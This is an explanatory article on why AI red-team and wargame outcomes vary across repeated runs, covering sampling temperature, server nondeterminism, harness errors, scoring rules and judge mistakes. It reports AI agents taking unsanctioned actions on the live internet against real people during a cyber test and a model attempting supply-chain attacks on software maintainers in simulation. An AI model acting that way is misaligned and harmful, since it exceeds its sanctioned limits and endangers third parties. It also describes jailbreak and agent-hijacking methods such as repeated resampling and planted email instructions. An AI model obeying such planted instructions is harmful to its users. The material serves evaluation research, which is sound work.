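# Reproducibility of red-team and scenario exercise outcomes across repeated runs

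## What counts as repeating an exercise, and when does it matter?

Red-team exercises and scenario exercises are ways to find out what can go wrong before it does. In a red-team exercise on artificial intelligence (AI), people or programs probe an AI system to see what they can make it do. In a scenario exercise, such as a wargame or a tabletop game, players work through an invented crisis and deal with the consequences of their decisions. Both take time and money, so organisers often run an exercise only once or a few times and then report the outcome as a fact about the system or the situation.

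Whether that is safe depends on what would have happened on another day or with different participants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says researchers have questioned whether red-teaming can produce reliable and reproducible results. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* goes further, calling wargames "not reproducible" because they depend on human decisions and no two will ever be exactly alike. Readers can't make much use of either claim until they know which kind of repeat the writer meant and what the result was for.

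Here, an exercise is a planned red-team test or scenario game with a set-up, participants and a way of deciding the outcome. A run is one complete execution of an exercise; for a wargame, it is one play. The professions use these words differently. The US Department of Defense reserves "exercise" for events that move real forces and equipment, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Additional Actions Could Enhance DOD's Wargaming Efforts* (2023). NATO's wargamers treat red-teaming as a separate discipline and do not count a run without human players as a wargame.

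### One run of each

A red team is a group of evaluators who search a system for vulnerabilities, limitations and ways to misuse it. Practice otherwise varies a good deal, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) complains that the field has no consensus on scope, structure or criteria.

In the human version, a tester reads the organisers' instructions, opens a chat with the model and tries to get a harmful reply out of it. If the model refuses, the tester rewords the request or invents a role for the model to play. The tester flags the replies that look harmful, and the list of flagged replies is the outcome. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 human and automated exercises and reports that sessions last from thirty minutes to two weeks. Some organisers recruit specialists, while others invite the general public, a format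 that *Reality Check* (2025) lists as public red-teaming.

An automated run uses a language model as the tester. In Feffer and colleagues' own experiment, an attacker model received a set of instructions and wrote 100 attack prompts, then refined them against the target model with a published method called PAIR. Another model acted as the judge, the general term for the person, rule or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. The judge scored each reply out of ten, and six or more counted as a success. The outcome of the run was the share of attacks that succeeded. The study's 22,500 attacks made up 225 runs of 100 attacks each, one run for every pairing of 45 sets of instructions with five target models, so no pairing was repeated.

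Sometimes the AI system is the attacker. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" and has AI agents (language models that use software tools and act on their own) try to break in and steal data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, including reconnaissance, stealing credentials and moving between machines. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. The outcome of a run is how far the agent got before it finished or used up its computing budget.

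Scenario exercises differ mainly in their adjudication, or how someone decides the consequences of the players' moves. A seminar game has almost no adjudication. A facilitator might announce that a cyberattack has closed a port, let the players discuss what their ministry would do, then announce that the outage has spread and let them discuss again. The outcome is a record of what the players decided and why. In GAO's account, a tabletop exercise has more structure, with participants working through a scenario to find gaps in their capabilities. In a rule-based wargame, or "rigid Kriegsspiel", players might move pieces across a map while rules and mathematical tables determine the result of each clash.

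Larger exercises are also harder to repeat. A few people can play a small game around a table in a few hours. In May 2022, GAO staff watched a Navy logistics wargame with over 200 participants from more than 40 organisations. Events on that scale take months to prepare, and few sponsors will pay for ten of them.

### Four kinds of repeat

"Run it again" can mean at least four things, and the vocabulary for them is a mess. A committee of the US National Academies, in the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), found that what one field means by "reproducible" another means by "replicable". The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) simply swapped its definitions of the two in 2020, as ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) records. Two terms are enough here. Repeatability is agreement between runs by the same team with the same set-up. Reproducibility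 is agreement between runs by different teams or participants who follow the same design. (The National Academies' committee uses "reproducibility" more narrowly, for recomputing a result from the original data and code.)

The closest repeat of an exercise uses the same team and set-up. Under JCGM's *repeatability condition of measurement*, an entry in the international vocabulary of metrology (the science of measurement), the procedure, operators, equipment, operating conditions and place all stay the same, and little time passes between measurements. An automated red team can come close to this by running again, but a group of wargamers cannot, because they remember the first play. Where such a repeat is possible, agreement shows that chance within the exercise does not change the outcome much, but not that the outcome is right. The National Academies' committee illustrates the difference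 with an archery target, on which three arrows can land close together in the outer ring. If nobody knows where the bull's eye is, a tight cluster may only mean a consistent error.

A second possibility is to keep the design and the organisers but use new players, new testers or, in an automized exercise, a different attacker model. NATO Allied Command Transformation recommends running similar scenarios with different people, provided they are also qualified and informed. If the groups agree, the result does not depend on the personalities in one group. However, the agreement applies only to the participant pool, meaning the people from whom the organisers draw their players. For example, five groups of officers from one staff college can agree with each other but differ from five groups of diplomats.

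Repeating an exercise with new organisers is a harder test, because they have only the written design to work from. That design has to cover many details. Feffer and colleagues found thirteen dimensions on which red-team instructions vary, among them length, worked examples, definitions of harm, the expertise required, time limits and pay. They warn that two exercises that nominally test one system for one class of harm may share almost none of these properties. Reports of in-person events may also leave out clarifications that organisers gave on the day. So if a second set of organisers gets a different result, the cause may be a condition that the first set did not think to record. If the results agree, they probably come from the design rather than the first organisers' unwritten habits. JCGM's sensible rule for such comparisons is to state, as far as practical, what changed and what did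 not.

The loosest repeat keeps only the question and uses a new scenario, such as a different network or crisis. The National Academies' committee calls a finding that still holds in a different context "generalizable". Most readers assume a headline result is generalizable. When results disagree, this kind of repeat is the hardest to interpret, because the first result may have been a fluke, or both may be sound and the answer may depend on the scenario.

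None of these repeats requires the runs to be identical, which is why NATO's "not reproducible" settles less than it seems to. Two groups can make different moves on every turn and both end in a ceasefire. And if ten plays by one set of groups end in a ceasefire about as often as ten plays by another, the result has held up, although no play resembled any other. (Wargamers also dispute whether a wargame is an experiment in the first place.)

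### Existence proofs and measurements

Some uses of red-teaming do not require a repeat. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes one use as a kind of "existence proof", in which red-teaming produces examples of undesirable behaviour, including problems nobody had thought to look for, without trying to count them. One documented run is enough for that. If a chatbot has once given a stranger working instructions for a poison, a hundred later refusals do not change the fact that it can. The claim does require a good record of the system, the input and the reply, and a sound judgement that the reply was harmful.

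A scenario exercise gives a weaker existence proof. A single play can show that qualified people may choose to escalate in this scenario, but adjudication determines what follows in the game, so the play doesn't show that the escalation would have had the same consequences in reality. NATO Allied Command Transformation says that wargames give insight into possible outcomes, but warns against using them alone to predict likely ones.

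A run in which nothing bad happened does not prove that nothing bad can happen. Red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists this among the method's challenges, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same warning, especially for teams with limited access or resources. Feffer and colleagues add that an exercise cannot rule out harms that its instructions never told anyone to look for.

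Other questions require measurement, such as how often an attack works, which of two systems is safer, or what players usually do. A single run is close to useless for answering them, because the answers depend on how much results vary between runs, which one run can't show. On this view, an attack success rate (the share of attack goals that the judge counts as met) is an estimate of how often attacks would succeed beyond the ones that were run.

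The results from The Last Ones can serve both purposes. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and 22 of the 32 steps on average. The institute concluded that the model is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended systems once it has access to the network, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. This is an existence claim, which a single success would have supported. The success rate of three in ten is a rough measurement. If the true rate were 30%, an evaluator who ran the test only once would have had a 70% chance of seeing no completed attack, and might have reported that the model could not do it.

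### Ten invented runs

The statistical words that measurement needs are easier to follow on a small example. Suppose that a team attacks one AI system ten times, with the same twenty attack goals each time, and meets this many goals in successive runs:

4, 7, 5, 6, 3, 8, 5, 6, 9, 7

Each number is the outcome of one run. Together, the outcomes form a distribution, which here clusters around 5 to 7 goals with a few runs on either side. The mean across the ten runs is 6 goals, or 30 per cent. A team that had stopped after a single run could, in good faith, have reported anything from 15 to 45 per cent for the same system.

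Variance measures how widely the runs scatter. It is the sum of the runs' squared distances from the mean (30) divided by one less than the number of runs (9), which gives 3.3. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 1.8 goals, which is roughly how far a run tends to fall from the mean. The standard error estimates how far the mean itself would move if the team repeated all ten runs. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, so 1.8 divided by 3.16, or about 0.58. Adding runs shrinks the standard error because it improves the estimate of the system's average, but it doesn't make the system less erratic, so the standard deviation stays about the same.

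A confidence interval uses the standard error to give a range for the long-run mean. For ten independent runs with a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the usual 95 per cent interval is the mean plus or minus 2.26 standard errors, here from 4.7 to 7.3 goals. If many teams did ten-run studies and each computed its interval this way, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true long-run mean. Because the interval estimates the mean, individual runs can fall outside it, as four of the ten above do, but people often misread it as a forecast of the next run.

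The ten numbers do not determine what the true mean is a mean of. That depends on the estimand, the quantity in the world that a result is meant to estimate. For ordinary AI tests, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes performance on exactly the questions in the test from performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The second estimand has a wider confidence interval because the choice of questions adds uncertainty, so two models can differ clearly on the first and not on the second. In the invented example, the interval from 4.7 to 7.3 applies to this team, this set-up and these twenty goals. It would be too narrow, by an unknown amount, as an estimate of what another red team would find or how the system would fare on other goals, because the team and the goals never changed.

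The same arithmetic shows why "did the second team get the same result?" often has no yes-or-no answer. If a second team also does ten runs, with the same scatter, and averages 7, the gap of one goal is about 1.2 times its standard error, so chance could easily account for it. With a hundred runs each, the same gap would be nearly four standard errors, and chance would be a poor explanation. The National Academies' committee therefore suggests looking at how close the means are, how similar the scatter is, and how likely it is that both sets came from one distribution. These comparisons can lead to different conclusions, and which matters most depends on the purpose.

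### Where the spread comes from

A single outcome mixes several sources of variation, and nobody can separate them by staring at it. In order, from the inside of the exercise outwards, they are:

1. The AI system. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same input can lead to different replies. A scenario exercise with only human players and no AI tools lacks this source.
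2. The scoring. Judges can disagree with each other, or with themselves on another day. A fixed scoring rule behaves differently: it does not scatter one team's runs, but it can shift all of them together, and the shift shows up only when somebody compares them with runs scored under another rule.
3. Chance in the rules, such as dice, shuffled cards or random draws in a simulation. Designers put this in on purpose, and it is the one source whose size they can work out in advance.
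4. The participants: who they are, what they know, and how they get on as a group. Repeats with the same people leave most of this hidden.
5. The scenario, together with the instructions that present it. However many times a team reruns one scenario, it learns nothing about how the outcome would differ in another.

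## Why does the same AI system behave differently when an exercise is rerun?

An automated red team can rerun an exercise with the same prompts, target and scoring rule and still get a different outcome. One cause is that the model chooses its words partly at random. The servers that run the model and the test software that relays messages can also affect the outcome, and the provider may change the model between runs.

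### Random sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Software converts the scores into probabilities and then draws a token at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. For a token with score *z* at temperature *T*, the probability is

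*p* = exp(*z*/*T*) ÷ (the sum of exp(*z*/*T*) over all tokens)

Suppose a reply to a harmful request can begin with only two tokens, "Sorry" with a score of 2 and "Sure" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the reply begins with "Sorry" 73% of the time. At 0.3 this rises to 97%, and at zero the software always takes the top-scoring token instead of sampling. The first token also affects the rest of the reply, because the model computes every later score from the text so far.

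The random draws start from a number called the seed, so changing only the seed shows how much chance alone alters the replies. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested this for refusals by putting 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models (models whose developers publish the files needed to run them). Each model answered every request twenty times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, and a judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label across the twenty replies. At a fixed temperature of 1, changing the seed alone changed the label for between 13% and 24% of the requests.

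How alarming these flips are depends on the type of request. Larsen counted a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies shared a label. By that measure, 89% of the requests for copyrighted text were unstable. None of the requests about self-harm were, though there were only 15 of them. Many flips were between a refusal and a partial answer, and when Larsen merged those two labels, the average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. All four models are small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, so these percentages may not hold for larger models.

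The models did not always become more compliant as the temperature rose. Full compliance was rarest at a temperature of 1, at 3.0% of replies, possibly because some replies had become too garbled to help anyone. Changing the temperature can therefore raise or lower an attack's success rate as well as make it vary more, and two teams that do not report the temperature may unknowingly have measured different things.

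### Why temperature zero is not enough

Between 5% and 12% of Larsen's requests flipped even at temperature zero, where the model does not sample randomly. Some of those flips came from the judge, which ran at its own temperature. For Qwen 2.5, the judge gave mixed labels to nine sets of five identical replies, which accounts for at least 9 of that model's 81 flips. But the replies often changed too. Qwen 2.5 wrote the same reply all five times for only 18% of the requests, and Llama 3.1 did so for 73%.

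Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains how the same AI system can behave differently when rerun. A large language model does billions of additions for every token, and their order can change the total because computers store numbers to a limited number of digits. For example, if a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, the 0.1 is lost to rounding and the answer is 0. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, the answer is 0.1.

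Thinking Machines, an AI company, attributes the differences to batch size. To save time, a server processes requests from many users together, and its software divides up the sums differently for large and small batches. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other users' traffic can change the rounding when a tester sends the same prompt twice. The usual explanation is that graphics chips do many additions at once and finish them in an unpredictable order. The company thinks this misses the real cause, since a chip that repeats the same matrix multiplication a thousand times gets exactly the same answer every time.

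The rounding usually doesn't change which token ranks first, but it can when two tokens are nearly tied. Thinking Machines asked a large model, Qwen3-235B, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City. In total, the model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

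The company then changed the server software so that it adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 replies came out identical. The new software was slower. In a separate test, a job that took 26 seconds on the standard software took 42 seconds on an improved version of the new software. Evaluators who run an open-weight model on their own machines can make the same change, but those who send requests to a provider's servers through its API have to accept the provider's batching. Even a fully deterministic run records only one path through an exercise, while users running the model at a higher temperature would encounter many.

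### How small differences grow over a long task

An AI agent attacking a computer network repeatedly issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next, so an early difference changes the input to every later step. If an agent has a 95% chance of making its usual choice at each of 20 steps, it will make that choice every time in only 36% of runs.

In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) measured how this affects outcomes. Over about 60 hours in March 2026, four models attacked the same practice target 100 times each. The target was a decoy machine with three deliberately vulnerable services. A run was a complete success if the agent exploited all three within 25 turns. The confidence intervals below use Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions.

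| Model | Complete successes in 100 runs | 95% interval | One or two services | None | How the other runs ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 77–91% | 7 | 8 | 8 quit within three turns, 7 ran out of turns |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 51–70% | 8 | 31 | API errors cut short all 39 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 46–65% | 44 | 0 | 23 ran out of turns, 21 declared the job finished too soon |
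| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 25 | 18–34% | 54 | 21 | 52 declared the job finished too soon, 20 quit within three turns, 3 ran out of turns |

A single run of GPT-4o-mini would have had a roughly even chance of going either way. The four models are no longer leading ones, so the rates are a poor guide to what current systems can do, but the spread is still instructive.

The routes varied even more than the outcomes. GPT-4o-mini went through the phases of the attack in 98 different sequences in its 100 runs, and its 56 successful runs all followed different sequences. Gemini used 48 different sequences. Erdem also used entropy to measure where the runs diverged. Entropy is zero when every run issues the same command and rises as the commands become more varied. For GPT-4o-mini it was 2.75 bits at the fourth step, equivalent to about seven equally common commands, and 4.56 bits at the sixth, equivalent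 to about 24. This variation makes the attack harder for a defender to recognise by its sequence of commands, but it doesn't matter to a team that only wants a success rate.

### Outages, test rules and silent updates

Erdem's success rates are less reliable for comparing models, because the models ran under different conditions. The most serious problem was that Anthropic, Claude's provider, was overloaded during the seven hours of Claude's runs. Of 1,135 requests to the company's servers, 91 returned an error. The harness (the software that carries messages between the model and the target) recorded these errors as refusals. It retried if an error came in the first two turns and otherwise ended the run.

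Erdem reported a 42% refusal rate for Claude in an earlier draft, but the logs later showed that all 91 entries contained the same overload message and none of the usual refusal phrases. The errors also came back in about half a second, while Claude's real replies took between two and five. Counting overload errors as refusals is an easy mistake to make, and a bad one for a safety evaluation because it makes the model look more cautious than it is.

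Claude's 61% success rate therefore partly reflects errors on Anthropic's servers. Forty-two runs met at least one error, and three of those still succeeded. All 58 runs without errors ended in complete success, compared with 85 of Gemini's 100. Erdem argues that the outage makes Claude's success rate less precise without biasing it. That is hard to accept, because the 39 runs that the outage cut short count as failures. Claude may well have been the most reliable attacker of the four.

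Two settings also differed between models. Erdem meant to run every model at a temperature of 0.3, but the requests to Anthropic left the setting out, so Claude ran at the default of 1. To save tokens, the harness sent the three cloud models only the opening messages and the ten most recent ones, while qwen, which ran locally, received the whole conversation. Qwen tried a password from one service on another in 57% of its runs and GPT-4o-mini did so in 49%, while Claude and Gemini never did. Memory alone does not explain the difference, because GPT-4o-mini saw the same shortened history as Claude and Gemini. Erdem concludes that the design cannot separate the effect of memory from the effect of the model.

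Harness rules affect outcomes even when nothing malfunctions. Erdem's harness prompted a model to move on if it repeated itself or stayed too long in one phase of the attack, and it stopped every run after 25 turns. GPT-4o-mini reached that limit in 72 runs. It had already succeeded in 49, but the other 23 counted as failures, and some might have succeeded with more turns. Another team with a 40-turn limit could report a higher success rate for the same model and target.

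The simple remedy for outages is to discard the failed calls and repeat them. Singh and Vempati (2026) did this in *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2*, which tested language models on tasks in particle-physics software. They treated timeouts, quota errors and server failures as invalid measurements, but counted a malformed answer from the model as a failure. Red teams have to be a little more careful, because a provider's safety filter may block a request on purpose, and that filter is part of the system they are testing.

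Silent updates are harder to deal with. Erdem warns that providers can change a hosted model's weights, safety training or API without users seeing it, and Singh and Vempati describe their results as a snapshot tied to a date and a configuration. Teams can reduce the risk by requesting a model by a dated version name, as Erdem did for Claude but not for GPT-4o-mini, although the provider may still change the software around it. A local copy of an open-weight model can stay fixed. With a hosted model, a team can periodically rerun old prompts to check whether the results have changed. It can also alternate between models during testing, as Erdem did, so that a problem on one night has less effect on any single model's results.

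### Why averages stay steady while single outcomes flip

Singh and Vempati found that models' overall scores varied little between repeats, even though some results on individual tasks changed. They ran ten models on their own hardware and gave each the same 28 tasks five times. A fixed program scored the answers, so none of the variation came from a judge. Of the 280 model-task pairs, 49 passed in some repeats and failed in others. Yet the models' average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of only about 0.013 between repeats. The number of tasks passed had a standard deviation of about one, and never differed by more than three between a model's best and worst repeat.

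Both results can be true because flips in opposite directions cancel. Each model had about five unsteady tasks out of 28. If each of the five were an independent coin toss, the number of passes would vary with a standard deviation of √(5 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 1.1 tasks, close to what Singh and Vempati observed. The average score varies even less because it includes partial credit, so one wrong value in an otherwise good answer can turn a pass into a fail but lower the score only slightly.

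Five repeats will also miss some unsteady tasks. A model that passes a task 90% of the time has a 59% chance of passing it five times in a row, which would make the task look stable. So the true share of unsteady tasks is probably higher than 49 in 280. Singh and Vempati caution that their repeats cover ten local models and no hosted ones.

Flips also cancel out only if they are independent. An outage or an update shifts many results in the same direction at once, and averaging runs from the affected period won't remove that shift. In Erdem's study, Claude's success rate against one of the three services fell from 84% in the first fifty runs to 54% in the second fifty, as the overload errors accumulated. The average from either half alone would have looked precise.

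An average that changes little between runs may still change too much to rank two similar systems. *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen AI agents on 107 planning and scheduling problems. It averaged one agent's results over three runs and reports a single run for each of the other thirteen. Kimi K2.6 passed 27.10% of the problems and DeepSeek V4 Flash 26.17%, a difference of one problem. If the agents' results vary nearly as much as those of the models that Singh and Vempati tested, a second run could easily reverse the order of these two.

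A model's average refusal rate may be irrelevant to a red team. If the model always refuses 27 dangerous requests but only sometimes refuses a 28th, its average will barely change between runs. But the 28th request may be for a nerve agent, and a team that tried it only once could have recorded a refusal.

### Behaviour that appears in a minority of runs

Some of the most worrying behaviour by AI agents appears in only a fraction of runs. The AI Security Institute had agents attempt one cyber security challenge 122 times, using several models. In ten of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to the institute's account in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*. This 8% rate combines the results for all the models used. Anthropic's Mythos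 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in those ten runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

As with The Last Ones, a short test could easily have missed the problem. If a behaviour appears in 8% of runs, there is a 43% chance that it won't appear in any of ten independent runs.

More runs help only if the behaviour can occur in the test. In a simulation by the institute, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted supply-chain attacks against simulated maintainers of open-source software (Socket, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*). Such attacks reach their victims through software they rely on.

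Other tests of Astra gave more reassuring results. OpenAI reports that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and workplace settings. Socket cites a simulation with 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks, against 73 for Sol. These results are compatible with the institute's because the tests gave the model different tasks and different opportunities to misbehave. Even many reruns of one test would not have revealed what happened in the others.

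## How do the scoring rule and the judge change the result?

Two teams can report different success rates from the same transcripts because each must decide which replies count as harmful and how to combine several attempts at one goal. Either decision can change the reported rate by tens of percentage points, even though the AI system is the same.

### Three ways to count the same attempts

Suppose that a red team tries ten attack goals five times each. One goal succeeds on all five attempts, one succeeds on three, three succeed once each, and the remaining five never succeed. From these transcripts the team could report any of three rates:

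- The one-shot rate is the success rate when each goal gets a single attempt. The best estimate is the average over all the attempts, which is 11 out of 50, or 22%.
- The at-least-once rate is the share of goals met in at least one of *K* attempts. Here *K* is 5 and the rate is 50%.
- The every-time rate is the share of goals met in all *K* attempts, here 10%.

The appropriate rate depends on the attacker. Someone with a free chatbot account can send the same request many times, so the at-least-once rate fits. Someone who plants an instruction in an email that an AI assistant will read once gets only one attempt, so the single-attempt rate fits. The every-time rate matters when a single failure would seriously set the attacker back, for example by alerting the defender.

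Using the at-least-once rate also means assuming the attacker can recognise a success. Someone who wants a phishing email can see which of fifty drafts is convincing, but someone with no knowledge of chemistry who receives fifty recipes for a poison, one of which works, probably can't tell which one it is.

The arithmetic is short. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *K* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. So the probability of at least one success is

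1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

and the probability of succeeding every time is *p*^*K*. In Erdem's experiment, GPT-4o-mini completed the whole attack in 56% of its runs. Given three tries, a model with that rate would succeed at least once 91% of the time and every time only 18% of the time.

Even when each attempt is very unlikely to succeed, the chance of at least one success rises quickly with the number of attempts. With *p* = 0.01 and 392 attempts, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99^392, or about 0.02, so the chance of at least one success is about 0.98. The figure of 392 attempts comes from a published comparison of two attacks.

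### A best-of-392 rate against a single attempt

In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested a new jailbreak (a method for getting around a model's safety training) on Llama 2 13B Chat. They reported a success rate of 0.89, compared with 0.31 for an established method called GCG, and concluded that their method was more effective. In a position paper at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, Chouldechova and colleagues examined how each number was produced.

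GCG searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request. Huang and colleagues ran the search for 500 steps, added the final string and let the model answer once. Their own method leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control random sampling. They drew eight replies at each of 49 settings, or 392 replies per request, and the judge assessed only the one that a scoring model picked as most promising. GCG's 0.31 is therefore the success rate for a single attempt, while their method's 0.89 is close to the rate of at least one success in 392 attempts. A fairer test would have counted GCG as successful if any of 392 strings from its search had worked.

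Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the experiment to see how much the counting rule mattered. They kept the 100 requests and 49 settings but drew 49 replies per request at every setting, and they added two temperatures higher than any in the original study. For Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the at-least-once rate over 49 replies rose as sampling became more random. Huang and colleagues had claimed that some settings make a model more vulnerable. On this evidence, the settings mainly made the replies more varied, which raised the chance that at least one of the 49 would count as a success. The smaller Llama 2 7B Chat fits this explanation less well, because its one-shot rate also rose noticeably with temperature.

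How can one rate stay flat while the other climbs? The answer lies in how *p* differs between requests. Here are three invented systems, each facing 100 requests:

| Chance of success per attempt | One-shot rate | At least once in 49 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 requests always succeed, 80 never do | 20% | 20% |
| 16 always succeed, 80 succeed 5% of the time, 4 never do | 20% | 90% |
| All 100 succeed 20% of the time | 20% | Almost 100% |

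Retrying doesn't help in the top row, because every request there either always fails or always succeeds. Most requests in the middle row have a small chance of success, and 49 attempts are enough for most of those to succeed at least once. Raising the temperature had a similar effect in the rerun. It lowered the chance of success for many requests, but more requests went from practically zero to slightly above it.

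The formula works for one request at a time. To get the at-least-once rate for a whole set, a team has to apply it to each request and then average the results. The table also shows that applying it to the average *p* gives too high an answer whenever requests differ in *p*.

Repeating a request unchanged can be a strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' comparison of jailbreaks and sent each one to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a temperature of 2.0. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In the original comparison, the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% on that model, also with about 50 tries, and most of the others had stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. Still, researchers who report an at-least-once rate for a new jailbreak should show that it beats simple resampling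 before calling it effective.

Readers often can't tell which rate a paper reports. "Top-1" has at least two meanings in the jailbreaking literature. With three attack templates and ten goals, template A might work on goals 1 to 4, B on goals 4 to 7, and C on goals 7 to 9. The top-1 rate is 90% if a goal counts when any template meets it, but 40% if top-1 means the score of the single best template. The second version is also too optimistic as a forecast if the team picks the best template using the same goals it reports on.

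Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, list mixing single-attempt and many-attempt success rates among the common faults of safety testing. Results can also vary under a single scoring rule. When they ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and always counted an attack as successful if at least one attempt succeeded, the rate ranged from 71% to 85% across slightly different implementations, any of which a careful researcher might have chosen. Leaving out the system message (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) lowered the rate to 47%.

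Readers usually can't convert one kind of published rate into another, because doing so requires the outcome of every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments partly because the logs from earlier work were not detailed enough to reanalyse.

### Twenty-five tries at hijacking an agent

The choice of rate matters for AI agents too. Attackers can hijack an agent by getting it to follow instructions hidden in the emails, files or websites it reads. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes a test of this risk. The US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and part of NIST, published the results in January 2025.

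CAISI tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace with tools for email, files and other everyday jobs. In each scenario, the agent was working on a legitimate task from its user when it encountered a planted instruction to carry out one of five malicious tasks. The average success rate of the attacks rose from 57% with one attempt per attack to 80% with 25. CAISI argues that the higher figure may be more realistic because an attacker who can easily retry will probably get through eventually.

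Repeating the attacks over 25 tries raised the success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attack had a 57% chance on each independent try, the rate would have reached practically 100%, so some attacks must almost never have worked, however often the team repeated them. Other attacks might have worked where those failed. In a separate part of the study, red-teamers designed new attacks for this particular model and raised the success rate from 11%, for the strongest existing attack, to 81%.

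Averaging over tasks is also a scoring decision. The five tasks ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and sending a ransom demand, and a plain average gives them equal weight. CAISI found that success rates differed widely between tasks, and that the agent often ran a malicious script, which could enable many other attacks. File theft succeeded less often, but CAISI warns against dismissing it, since the damage would be much greater.

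### When the judge is wrong

The discussion so far has assumed a perfect judge. Real judges make mistakes, and counting them requires a definition of success. Chu and colleagues reported a success rate above 80% for requests about political activities on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in that category with OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly violate it in one case, was borderline in seven, and was clearly allowed in two. Several requests began with "Can you" and could reasonably be read as questions about the model's abilities. A high success rate in this category is therefore weak evidence about whether the models' safeguards worked.

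Suppose now that the definition is clear. Let α be the true one-shot rate, TPR (the true positive rate) the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR (the false positive rate) the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. The rate that the team can expect to report is

expected rate = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally safe systems. Attacks actually succeed half the time on both, and the judge labels 80% of replies correctly for both, but the expected measured success rates are 0.46 for the first system and 0.60 for the second. The rates differ because the judge makes a different mix of mistakes on each system. It follows from these figures that the judge correctly labels 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second.

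More runs would only narrow the confidence intervals around 0.46 and 0.60 and make the false difference look more certain. A team that knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for α:

α = (reported rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

Both systems then come out at 0.5. But the team has to measure the judge's error rates separately for each system, by comparing its labels with trustworthy ones. A single figure for overall accuracy does not help, as the example shows.

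False alarms distort at-least-once rates even more, because they accumulate just as real successes do. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of refusals, independently each time, has about a 40% chance of flagging at least one refusal in 50. If the model refuses all of 392 attempts, the chance is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues assumed a perfect judge when they analysed counting rules, so some of the 83% from plain resampling may be false alarms. Huang and colleagues found that their judge flagged some replies containing only control markers, and had to filter them out.

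Judges' error rates do differ between the systems being tested in practice. Andriushchenko and colleagues, who developed another of the jailbreaks in Chu's comparison, noticed that their judges often misclassified one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models. They also scored their attack with two judges. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet, so the choice of judge changed which model looked safer.

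### How often judges disagree

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in Garak, a widely used open-source program that sends prepared attacks to a model and reports a success rate for each category. They collected about 23,000 replies from three models, all at temperature zero, across 25 attack categories. Two judges then labelled the same replies: Garak's built-in judge, which mostly looks for keywords and patterns, and the language model Grok 4.1, which was given general instructions on what counts as a successful attack.

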